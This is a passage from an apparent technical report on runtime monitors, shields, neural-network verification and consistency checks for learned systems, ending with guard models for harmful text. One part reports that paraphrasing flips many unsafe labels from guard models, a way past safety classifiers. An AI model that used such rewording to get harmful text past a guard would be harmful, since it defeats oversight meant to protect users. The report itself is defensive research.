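The proofs use real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round, so a formula that is barely true in the proof can be evaluated as false on a chip, or the reverse. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses a chain of tools to turn a verified model into machine code, with proofs that each stage preserves safety. The code stores every number as a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit integers, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If rounding leaves *p* + *Tv* somewhere between −0.01 and 0.01, the program cannot tell whether it is positive and uses the fallback as though the check had failed.

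The researchers tested the code on a small robot that drives towards an obstacle at up to 25 cm/s and makes a new decision at least every 0.22 seconds. It can cover 5.5 cm in that time, so the controller monitor lets it keep driving only if the obstacle is at least that far away; otherwise, it must stop. They started the robot 75 cm from the obstacle and tested it with a correct controller and with one that suddenly switched to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away.

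VeriPhy's model monitor is looser than the one for the car. It requires only that enough distance remains for the rest of the round, rather than comparing the robot's position with an exact prediction. For the car at −15 m/s, *p*⁺ must be greater than 15 × (0.5 − *t*⁺). If the car is at 1.0 m after 0.4 seconds, the alarm sounds because the car needs more than 1.5 m. If it is at 1.0 m after the full 0.5 seconds, the right-hand side is zero and the check passes. This version gives fewer false alarms, but it would have missed the refuted model in the earlier example.

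If this monitor fails, the verified program leaves its control loop and returns to whatever recovery code the user has written. Bohrer and colleagues claim no safety guarantee beyond that point. Their proofs also assume that the sensor drivers report true values. The robot's distance sensor was accurate only to within 3 cm, so the researchers used a safety margin to cover the error. The experiment shows that the verified code is fast and precise enough for a slow robot, but it gives little evidence of how often false alarms would occur in a car in traffic.

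### Scoring a rule over time

Some rules cover a longer stretch than one round, like the earlier motorway rule that gives a car 3 seconds to restore a gap of 40 m. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for such rules about measured quantities. With *d* for the gap, the rule is

G ( *d* < 40 → F₍₀,₃₎ *d* ≥ 40 )

where G means "always" and F₍₀,₃₎ means "at some point in the next 3 seconds".

An STL monitor can return a robustness score as well as a verdict. The score is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it, and its size shows by how much. The condition *d* ≥ 40 scores *d* − 40. "At some point" takes the highest score in its window, and "always" takes the lowest score over the run. "If A then B" takes the higher of B's score and A's score with its sign reversed.

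In the earlier example, a car cuts in 20 m ahead, and braking at 3 m/s² widens the gap to only 33.5 m in 3 seconds. At the moment of the cut-in, the "at some point" part scores 33.5 − 40 = −6.5, and the "if" part, with its sign reversed, scores −20. The higher of the two is −6.5, and every later moment scores better, so the run has a robustness of −6.5 m. Braking at 5 m/s² would have widened the gap to 42.5 m and raised the robustness to +2.5 m.

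The score has two drawbacks as a safety check. If the gap is still short one second after the cut-in, the monitor can't yet give a verdict, because the car has two seconds left to restore it. The score also doesn't account for how the cars are moving. Under the rule "always keep more than 10 m", a gap of 20 m scores +10 whether the car ahead is pulling away or the car behind is closing at 20 m/s and will break the rule in half a second. The ModelPlex formula avoids this second problem because it includes the cars' motion. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, likewise consider temporal logics too coarse for complex continuous dynamics and write their rules as hybrid models instead.

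### Changing the action

A monitor that only reports problems leaves the response to something else. Runtime enforcement instead puts a component between the controller and the machine, where it can alter the commands. Sarwar and colleagues' enforcer can suppress a command, delay it or insert a new one.

The demonstration uses a simulated cruise control with a faulty controller. The car starts at 10 m/s, 95 m behind a car that drives at a constant 50 km/h, and must stay more than 10 m behind it. The controller sends commands once a second, and without the enforcer it eventually brings the car too close. With the enforcer, the car stays more than 10 m behind throughout. At 1 second, the controller sends a command to accelerate, but the hybrid model allows this only when the gap exceeds 100 m, so the enforcer delays the command until 1.29 seconds. At 5.22 seconds the gap drops below 100 m,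 and the enforcer inserts a command to hold the speed. At 9 seconds it suppresses another command to accelerate, and at about 10.67 seconds it inserts a command to slow down. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per command on average, which is negligible in a system that issues one a second, but the average doesn't show how long the slowest response took.

Sarwar and colleagues formally require an enforcer to change only what it must. But this requirement applies to the rule as the hybrid model expresses it, which can be much stricter than the original rule. When the enforcer delayed the first command, the gap was nearly 99 m and still growing. At 9 seconds the car was doing about 19 m/s with a gap of 79 m, whereas the study's formula for a safe speed allows about 32 m/s at that distance. Neither request to accelerate was dangerous when it was made.

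Enforcement also needs a safe action to be available. Sarwar and colleagues call a rule enforceable if every permitted state has some action that leads to another permitted state. "Stay more than 10 m behind" fails this test if it permits a car to be 11 m behind while closing at 20 m/s, because the car can't brake hard enough to stay more than 10 m behind. The designers therefore have to shrink the set of permitted states in advance. In the cruise-control study, they did this by assuming braking of 6 m/s² and a constant speed for the car ahead. If that car brakes, the enforcer's calculation no longer holds, and the only way to find out why is to check the model itself.

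Engineers use the same idea to restrain a learned controller, and then usually call the component a shield. A shield can act before the learner chooses, by offering only the permitted actions, or afterwards, by replacing a forbidden one. For the car 10 m from the wall, the first kind offers only velocities above −20 m/s. The second kind lets the learner ask for −25 m/s and replaces this with a permitted velocity. Replacing it with a full stop is the cautious choice. A replacement of −19 m/s stays closer to what the learner wanted but may leave only half a metre. Platzer describes how monitors from a verified model can play this role for a reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error. (In one variant, justified speculative control, the learner regains its freedom when the model monitor fails.)

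A shield works even while the learner is still changing, because it checks actions regardless of how the learner produces them. But its protection is only as good as its model. In the earlier example, the shield would have allowed the −1.9 m/s command that sent the car into the wall.

### Monitoring a perception network

Every formula so far needs a measured position or gap. In many vehicles, a neural network estimates this measurement from camera images. No equation predicts what the network should output for a given set of pixels, so engineers can only use monitors that look for signs that something is wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these monitors into three types and applies one of each to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

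The first type of monitor checks the operating conditions. In the landing study, it checks, without using the image, whether six measurements of the aircraft's position and attitude lie within set ranges. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll more than 10 degrees either way. Engineers can verify this monitor like any other rule-based software. The network's stated operating conditions also include clear daylight, but the dataset contains no weather information, so the monitor can't check for fog.

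The second type looks for inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution inputs). The researchers computed four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a statistical distribution to each property. At runtime, the monitor rejects an image if any of the four values is at the extremes of its distribution, for example in the outermost 1 per cent. At that setting, the four checks together may reject up to 4 per cent of images that resemble the training data.

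The third type of monitor examines the network's internal activations or its outputs. For one such monitor, the researchers recorded the values in the last layer before the output for every correct detection on the training images. They grouped these records and bounded each group with a box, which sets a minimum and maximum for each value. A new detection triggers an alarm if its values fall outside every box. Other monitors of this type reject detections with low confidence scores, compare the outputs of several networks, or check whether a runway vanishes from one frame to the next.

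Many published "out-of-distribution" detectors actually read the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues put these detectors in the third type, because an odd activation may come from an unusual image or from a network that misreads an ordinary one. Fixing the first problem calls for more varied training data, but fixing the second may not.

### How the landing study tests its monitors

The study uses a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, and a public set of synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. The researchers kept only the 7,868 of 12,212 training images (64 per cent) that met the position and attitude limits. They trained the detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five others. Splitting by runway matters because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would make the detector look better than it is.

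The main test set contains 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways. For a second test, the researchers made 33,180 more images by corrupting each original in five ways (brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise) at three strengths each. The corruptions left the position data unchanged, so the operating-conditions monitor can't detect them, and the second test covers only the other two monitors.

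A detection counts as correct only if the area that the predicted and true boxes share is at least 70 per cent of the area that they cover together. If the model misses even one runway or detects one that isn't there, the whole image counts as wrong. The researchers score each monitor on three measures. Safety gain covers the wrong results that the monitor rejects, residual hazard covers the wrong results that it accepts, and availability cost covers the correct results that it rejects.

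An invented example shows why all three matter. Suppose the detector is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 60 of these along with 90 correct ones. The error rate among accepted images falls from 10 per cent to 4.7 per cent, since 40 of the remaining 850 are wrong. But 90 of the 150 alarms are false, and the aircraft loses a tenth of its correct detections.

These measures also separate unusual images from dangerous ones. If the detector can still find the runway well in a foggy image, rejecting that image reduces availability without improving safety. The detector may also fail on an image that looks ordinary.

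### What a statistical alarm leaves open

When a ModelPlex monitor passes, a theorem shows that the system is safe, provided the sensors are as accurate as the theorem assumes. The input and activation monitors in the landing study have no such theorem. An image with normal brightness, saturation, entropy and edges can still show a taxiway that the detector mistakes for a runway, and the activations of a wrong detection can fall inside a box that the researchers drew around those of correct ones.

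A low residual hazard in a test is therefore an average over the test images, and it applies to real landings only as far as they resemble those images. The landing study used synthetic images for both training and testing, and it judged each image separately. In a real approach, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a monitor that misses a mistake in one frame may well miss it in the next twenty.

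This weakness also affects the monitors that come with a proof. Suppose a camera network supplies the position of the car near the wall and reports 10 m when the true distance is 7 m. The controller monitor passes a command of −15 m/s, which appears to leave 2.5 m to spare, and the car hits the wall before the half-second is up. The model monitor may not warn of this beforehand, because if the network had always read 3 m too high, every earlier pair of readings would have fitted the model exactly.

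## Proving before deployment that a neural network obeys the rules

A controller monitor stops a forbidden command when the neural network issues it. Engineers can also try to prove, before the car goes into service, that the network will never issue one. Such a proof is most useful when there is no obvious fallback to replace a bad command.

The statement to prove is always that, for every input in some region, the network's output satisfies some condition. A program called a verifier tries to prove this and ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

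### Two neurons by hand

Return to the car near the wall. It is *p* metres away, its controller runs at least every half second, and the controller monitor requires *p* + 0.5*v* > 0. Suppose a network with two neurons chooses the velocity:

*h*₁ = max(0, *p* − 4), *h*₂ = max(0, *p* − 10), *v* = −3*h*₁ + 3*h*₂

Each neuron is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The car therefore stands still within 4 m of the wall and drives faster with distance beyond that, reaching its top speed of 18 m/s at 10 m. The verifier has to show that the margin *p* + 0.5*v* is positive for every *p* from 1 to 16.

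A crude method bounds each neuron separately. On this range, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 12, and *h*₂ between 0 and 6. The velocity is therefore at least −36 m/s, and the margin at least 1 − 18 = −17. This bound is correct but useless, because it combines the position of a car 1 m from the wall with the speed of a car much further away.

Bounds that depend on *p* are tighter. Between 1 and 16 m, *h*₁ is at most 0.8(*p* − 1) and *h*₂ is at least 0. The margin equals *p* − 1.5*h*₁ + 1.5*h*₂, so it is at least 1.2 − 0.2*p*, which falls to −2 at 16 m. Replacing the lower bound of 0 on *h*₂ with a sloping line can raise the worst case to −0.8, but no slope makes it positive.

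The verifier now splits the problem in two, according to whether the second neuron is on.

- If *p* is at most 10, *h*₂ is zero. On this shorter range *h*₁ stays below the line ⅔(*p* − 1), so the margin is at least *p* − (*p* − 1) = 1.
- If *p* is at least 10, both neurons are on and the car drives at exactly 18 m/s. The margin is *p* − 9, which is again at least 1.

Both cases are positive, so the rule holds on the whole range, and the verifier did not need to split on the first neuron. If the network used 3.4 instead of 3, the top speed would be 20.4 m/s and the first case would fail. Then *p* = 10 would be a counterexample, with a margin of −0.2.

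Real verifiers work much the same way on a larger scale. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes the core step as computing a lower bound on the output, and notes that the problem is NP-complete. In practice, this means no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so a verifier's speed depends mostly on how many splits its bounds let it avoid.

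### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

The field's classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The 300 neurons can be on or off in up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number.

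Ten rules restrict the scores over given ranges of the inputs. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The first attempts took between seconds and days per problem, and some never finished.

These problems are now easy. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three verifiers settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The rule held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The organisers of this annual competition test all verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. The table gives some results for the 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN.

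| Network | Parameters | Region that one rule covers | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | every state in a bounded space | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | a box around variants of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | changes to one or more pixels of one photograph | 18 of 18 |
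| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | small changes to one picture | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | small changes to one picture | 125 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has almost two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the verifier settled all the VGG16 problems and little more than three fifths of the transformer problems. This is partly because transformers contain operations more complicated than ReLUs. The selection of problems also matters, because the transformer benchmark excludes problems that a basic method could prove and those where a standard attack found a counterexample.

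The safety certificates are the closest to this report's subject because each is a learned safety model. The verifier has to show that every state the certificate marks as safe meets the safety constraint, and that the machine's next state is also marked as safe. These proofs cover the whole state space, but the networks are tiny and describe the machine's state with only two to six numbers.

α,β-CROWN also won in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main change that year was a new format for the rules, which allows nonlinear arithmetic and rules about several networks at once. Both had been hard or impossible to write in the old format, although rules about braking need the first.

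### From one decision to a whole trip

A proof about ACAS Xu concerns a single piece of advice. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that such a proof alone can't show that a machine is safe, because each output of the network changes what the machine does and so changes the network's next input.

One remedy is to compute, after each decision, a set that contains every state the machine could have reached. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for tools that do this. In its cruise-control problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons makes a decision every tenth of a second. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tools have to show that the gap stays safe for the next 5 seconds, which covers 50 decisions. Each computed set is somewhat too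 large, and the excess can build up from one decision to the next, so it is hard to prove anything about a two-hour trip this way.

Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, starts from a proof that any controller that obeys the controller monitor keeps the system inside the invariant. A verifier then checks that the network's output passes the monitor in every state inside the invariant. If the check succeeds, no command from the network can take the car out of the invariant, so checking one fixed region establishes safety for unlimited time without tracing the car's path.

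The proof can be short, as it is for the two-neuron network. The invariant is *p* > 0, and the proof above covered the range from 1 to 16 m. The car stands still when it is closer than 1 m, so the margin is *p*. It drives at 18 m/s beyond 16 m, so the margin there is *p* − 9. The monitor therefore passes at every positive position, and the car never reaches the wall.

Real braking rules are harder to verify because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, and most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built a tool, now called NCubeV, that replaces the curves in a rule with straight-line approximations and passes the simpler problems to an ordinary verifier. If that verifier finds a counterexample, NCubeV uses exact arithmetic to check whether it breaks the original rule or only the approximation. For ReLU networks the method is complete, meaning that with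 enough time it always reaches the right answer. It can also list every region of the state space where the network breaks the rule. On a vertical collision-avoidance system for aircraft, it proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and listed the failures in others.

### The highway study

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the whole method to a car on a simulated motorway. The organisers of a case study had supplied a written specification, a driving simulator called highway-env and some trained networks. The paper focuses on a car that follows another in a single lane.

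Their model lets the car in front brake or accelerate in any way that its engine and brakes allow. The following car makes a decision at least every *T* seconds, and can count on braking at a rate of at least *b*, while the car in front may brake at up to *B*. If *d* is the distance between the two cars' positions, *L* is the length of a car, and *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the main part of the invariant is

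*d* + *u*²/2*B* − *v*²/2*b* > *L*

If this condition holds and both cars brake now, they stop without touching, even in the worst case. The controller monitor always permits braking, but it permits holding speed only if the condition still holds after subtracting a further *vT*, the distance the car covers before its next decision. The rule for accelerating is even stricter.

For illustration, suppose both cars are 5 m long, drive at 30 m/s and brake at 5 m/s², and the rear car makes a decision every second. The invariant then requires *d* to exceed 5 m, but the rear car can safely hold its speed only if *d* exceeds 35 m. Between those distances, the network must learn to brake. If the rear car's guaranteed braking were only 3 m/s², the invariant alone would require *d* to exceed 65 m.

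KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds to check the proof for a car driving behind another. The proof shows that any controller that obeys the monitor avoids a collision forever. That left the question of whether a trained network obeys the monitor.

The supplied networks failed before the researchers had verified anything. According to the specification, the command "brake" slows the car, but in the simulator's supplied configuration it lowered a target speed by one step, and a separate controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowered the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerated. No theorem about braking applied, so the researchers switched the simulator to direct commands (brake, hold speed, accelerate) and trained their own network.

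NCubeV found 14,917 regions of the state space where this network broke the rule, and took 3.6 hours to list them. The researchers then started simulations from a representative point in each region. They found 538 crashes when the front car drove as it normally does in the simulator, all of which the network could have avoided by braking. They found 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. There are fewer crashes than regions because a car that breaks the rule loses its guarantee, but whether it crashes depends on what the front car does.

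The researchers also ran the network 1,000 times from starting states inside the invariant, with a front car that braked hard and a rear car that had only its minimum braking force. It crashed in 99.6 per cent of the runs. With either a monitor that overrode forbidden commands or a shield that chose the network's most probable permitted command, it never crashed. The average reward, the simulator's measure of good driving, rose from 5.4 to 16.5 in both cases.

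Prebet and colleagues trace the failure to the training simulation, in which the network had driven flawlessly. The simulated front cars rarely braked hard, the network's own car always had full braking force, and the starting states probably came from a small part of the possible range.

### A perfect test record and 11,059 failures

The researchers trained a second network on more dangerous situations. They made 80 per cent of the starting states satisfy the invariant, and in each control round a car had a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop. They also fixed the braking rate at 5 m/s², which made the task easier. They cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons because the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the size of the network.

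In 1,000 runs with braking cars, the new network had no crash. NCubeV nevertheless found 11,059 regions in which it broke the rule, after 1.9 hours. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes with normal traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car. (The number of regions doesn't show that the second network was safer than the first. Regions differ in size, and the second check covered up to five cars where the first covered two.)

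The two results are compatible. A run of 1,000 crash-free trips supports, with 95 per cent confidence, a crash rate below about 0.3 per cent, but only for trips that start the way the test trips did. The verifier searches the whole invariant, including states that random sampling almost never picks. How much the counterexamples matter in traffic depends on how often real cars get into those states, which neither method measures. But a single counterexample refutes a claim of safety in every state, and neither network in the study passed verification.

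Some of the crashes also seemed to refute the theorem. In 181 cases with normal traffic and 40 with a braking front car, the rear car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could from the start, which the proof rules out.

The simulator's arithmetic caused the impossible crashes. The simulator uses Euler's method, which moves cars in short time steps and treats their speed as constant within each step. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² should stop in 40 m. If a simulator makes ten steps per second and uses the speed at the start of each, the car stops in 41 m. With a hundred steps per second, it stops in 40.1 m. When the researchers used shorter steps, the impossible crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes that the network had caused remained.

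The researchers used justified speculative control, the kind of shield that switches off when the model monitor fails. In early experiments, the simulator diverged from the model so often that the shield would have been off in most of the state space. The researchers therefore loosened the monitor to test only whether the current state was inside the invariant. They also had to widen the speed limits in that test, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds that its own specification forbids.

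An invariant check alone can't establish that the system follows the model, so the shield's zero crashes are only a good test result. The proof supporting that result is about a slightly different car from the one tested.

### Size and the region to cover

NCubeV took almost two hours to check the second highway network, which had 32 hidden neurons, while α,β-CROWN handles VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. This is mostly because the highway rule covers every combination of positions and speeds in the invariant, and includes squared speeds. A rule for VGG16 covers one photograph and its near neighbours, so the bounds can stay tight and most neurons never change state. NCubeV also listed every failure, which often takes longer than proving that there are none.

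A verifier can therefore prove a rule for a larger network if the rule covers few states, or a rule that covers many states if the network is small. These results give no reason to think that a verifier could soon prove a rule over the whole state space for a network the size of VGG16.

### Rules that nobody can write over pixels

A rule about gaps and speeds is easy to write when the network takes those quantities as inputs. A camera network receives thousands of pixel values, and there is no known formula for which values show a pedestrian ahead, so researchers prove substitute properties instead.

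The most common substitute is to prove that small changes to a given picture don't change the network's answer. In the vision-transformer problems, each colour value may change by 1/255 of its full range, which a person would hardly notice. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, moves the camera, but only by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. These proofs show that the network's answer is stable around a picture, so they don't help if the network misreads that picture.

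A third approach adds a second network that generates images. In one benchmark, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. The network under test then estimates the distance from the image. Joining the two gives a single network with five inputs, which makes it possible to write down the rule that the estimated distance must stay close to the input distance. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 21 problems in this benchmark, and the rule failed in 12 of them. This rule is much closer to the property that engineers want, but a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it accounts for dirt on the lens only if the generator can produce images that show it.

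Text has the same difficulty. The sentence classifiers in the table detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Researchers generated variants of each sentence, turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The verifier then tried to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label. It found a counterexample in 647 of 1,080 cases. A counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box, so neither a proof nor a counterexample directly shows how the network will label what users type.

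### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Rounding causes trouble for proofs about networks as well as for monitors. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample can break a rule on one machine and obey it on another. They therefore scored the 2025 competition twice, once with exact comparison and once with a tolerance of one millionth. On the CIFAR-100 problems, the tool NNV came first under exact comparison, declaring 190 rules true with no errors. With the tolerance, 19 of those verdicts counted as wrong and it came last.

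Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the region, but its output may miss the condition by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that needs this allowance earns full points but can't be used to penalise a tool that reported the rule as true. As they acknowledge, this makes the scoring reproducible without settling which answer is right in borderline cases. An engineer can avoid most such cases by proving a stricter rule than necessary, such as a margin of 10 cm where any positive margin would do.

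Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. One set of 50 problems in 2025 consisted entirely of false statements, with counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the set, found counterexamples to all of them. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the statements as true, and CORA wrongly reported 18. A counterexample can easily be confirmed by running the network on it, but a verdict of "true" is only as reliable as the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues say a long-term goal is for every such verdict to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

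### A verifier written by an AI

A verifier called vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, behind α,β-CROWN, which a large team developed over years of research. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines several known techniques with a method for splitting cases on graphics processors that the researchers describe as "maybe new".

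The scoring gives some reason to trust its answers. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that often made mistakes would score badly. But when tools disagree, the organisers count a rule as broken only if somebody produces a valid counterexample. A tool that wrongly reports that a rule holds can therefore earn full points if no rival finds a counterexample. Checkable proofs would fix this problem for every verifier, whether people or an AI wrote it.

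Even if verifiers need less computation, people must still choose what to prove. In the highway study, a faultless verifier would have accepted a rule that assumes the "brake" command makes the car brake, but the simulated car would still have sped up. Prebet and colleagues found that mismatch by analysing the networks' commands by hand. They changed the car rather than the model because the written specification supported the model. They point out that the model isn't always right and that such a specification may not always exist.

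## Checking learned judgements that have no physical model

A model's judgements about whether a patch of pixels is a car, or whether a message encourages self-harm, can't be checked against a physical rule like the braking rule, but they should be consistent with each other. What a detector finds in one video frame should match what it finds in the next, and a guard model's verdict should match the explanation given with it. As with the chess engine, these checks don't require knowing the correct answers, but a model that passes them can still be wrong.

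### A car that vanishes for one frame

Suppose an object detector marks a car in one frame of a street video, finds nothing in the next, and marks a car in almost the same place in the frame after that. Cars rarely disappear for a single frame, though a passing lorry can hide one, so the detector probably missed it. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) turned observations like this into model assertions, which are short functions that take a model's inputs and outputs and return a severity score, with zero meaning that no problem was detected.

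For the flicker assertion, a developer supplies a way to match objects across frames and a time limit *T*. The software then reports any object that appears, disappears and reappears within *T* seconds. The same template also flags a heart monitor that switches from one diagnosis to another and back within 30 seconds, because cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation. Another assertion projects the boxes from a car's laser scanner onto the camera image and counts those that overlap no camera box.

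Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. The researchers checked 50 random alarms from each of six assertions by hand, and between 88 and 100 per cent were real mistakes by the model. For the two assertions that follow vehicles over time, the false alarms occurred because the matching step had lost track of a vehicle. The detector had made some of the real mistakes with high confidence, up to the 94th percentile of all its boxes, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence boxes would have missed them.

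These figures measure how many alarms were justified, not how many mistakes the assertions missed. If the detector misses a car in every frame, there is no flicker to trigger an alarm. Flicker alarms also come late, because while the car is missing from the detector's output, the software can't distinguish a missed car from one that has driven away.

The assertion can also supply a correction by filling the gap with the average of the boxes on either side. Kang and colleagues retrained the street-video detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion, without new human labels. Its accuracy score rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100. Similar corrections produced smaller gains for the driving data (10.6 to 14.1) and the heart monitor (70.7 to 72.1 per cent).

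Fixy, a later system by Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, reduced the need to write each assertion by hand. It learns from existing data which values are usual, for example that a vehicle is likely to travel at 30 mph but not at 300, and ranks labels by how improbable they are. Its precision was up to twice that of the earlier assertions. It also found labelling errors in 70 per cent of the scenes in a popular driving dataset, which makes those labels less reliable for judging whether a detector is right.

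### Related questions with unknown answers

The appendix to *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* includes a type of assertion that suits text. It requires that a classifier's answer stay the same when words are replaced with synonyms. Fluri and colleagues, whose chess test needed no correct evaluations, went further by comparing answers to different but related questions. They put 380 questions about the future, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

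The correct answers were unknown, but they had to obey four relations. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. A paraphrased question must get the same answer as the original. The predicted world record for the 100 metres can't get slower in later years. Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong above 0.2. GPT-4 had strong violations in 10.9 per cent of cases for opposites, 12.5 per cent for paraphrases, 16.0 per cent for trends over time and 58.8 per cent for Bayes' rule.

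They then prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong violations for opposites fell to 2.9 per cent, but those for paraphrases rose to 17.3 per cent and those for Bayes' rule to 68.6 per cent. The last two figures are each based on only 50 to 100 questions, so the rises may be due to chance. But there is no sign that reducing one kind of inconsistency reduced the others, so a model tuned to pass one check still needs to be tested with the rest.

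The same study tested GPT-3.5-turbo on bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, and for altered versions of each suspect with a clearly better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5 per cent), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record.

These models are old, but researchers have since extended the method. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists further relations, such as the rule that P can't be more probable than Q if P implies Q. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) ran the paraphrase check on six guard models. Paraphrasing a text flipped less than 1 per cent of confident safe labels, but 36 to 75 per cent of confident unsafe labels. Several of the rates for unsafe labels are simple fractions, such as a half and three fifths, so those groups were probably small and the exact figures deserve little weight. The difference is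 still too large to ignore, because flips from unsafe to safe let harmful text through.

### Combining category scores with logic

Many guard models score a text separately for several categories of harm, and the scores can conflict. Suppose a guard gives a text a probability of 0.8 for "self-harm instructions" but only 0.3 for "self-harm". Instructions for self-harm are a kind of self-harm content, so the second score should be at least as high as the first. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) builds such rules into the guard, which adjusts the scores to fit them.

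The method lists every combination of true and false categories and multiplies the scores to get a probability for each. The rule makes one combination impossible, so the method removes it and scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the last column.

| Instructions | Self-harm | From the scores | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.545 |
| yes | no | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0 |
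| no | yes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.136 |
| no | no | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.318 |

The probability of instructions is now about 0.55, and the probability of self-harm, the sum of the first and third rows, is about 0.68. The scores are coherent again, but we cannot tell from the calculation which of them was wrong. If the text contains instructions, the guard has weakened a correct detection from 0.8 to 0.55. If the text is harmless, the guard has raised a fairly good score of 0.3 to a false alarm of 0.68. The calculation also treats the two scores as independent, although both come from the same text.

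R2-Guard makes the impossible case less likely but doesn't exclude it. Each rule has a weight *w*, and R2-Guard multiplies the probability of every combination that obeys the rule by e^*w* before the scaling. The average learned weight was 5.57, which multiplies those probabilities by about 260. This leaves the impossible case a probability of about half a per cent, so the results are still 0.55 and 0.68. A rule with a low weight can reduce an inconsistency without removing it. With a weight of 1, the results would be 0.69 and 0.46, which still break the rule.

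Other rules connect the categories to the overall verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe". In the example, suppose the guard's own score for "unsafe" is 0.5. Excluding the cases in which the text contains self-harm but is safe raises the score to 0.76. Such rules remove only cases in which the text is safe, so on their own they can only raise the overall score, even for harmless texts.

Kang and Li used 35 rules that connect a category to the verdict and 17 that connect categories to one another. They measured how well the guard ranked unsafe texts above safe ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Taking the highest category score gave an average of 0.833 over six datasets. Adding the rules about the verdict gave 0.841, and adding the rules among categories as well gave 0.882, so most of the gain depended on relations between categories. This measure doesn't show how many harmless texts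 score above a fixed threshold such as 0.5.

The guard also depends on its rules being true. One of its 17 rules is that a text expressing an intention to self-harm contains no instructions for it, but a message can do both. If a text scores 0.9 in both categories, excluding the combination lowers each score to 0.47. The overall verdict hardly changes, because the probability that at least one category applies is still 0.95, but a system that handles the two categories differently would receive misleading labels.

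### Letting a logic program apply the policy

In R2-Guard, the rules change the learned scores. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead separates the learned model from the rules. A language model fills in the facts, and a program in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities, works out what the policy implies.

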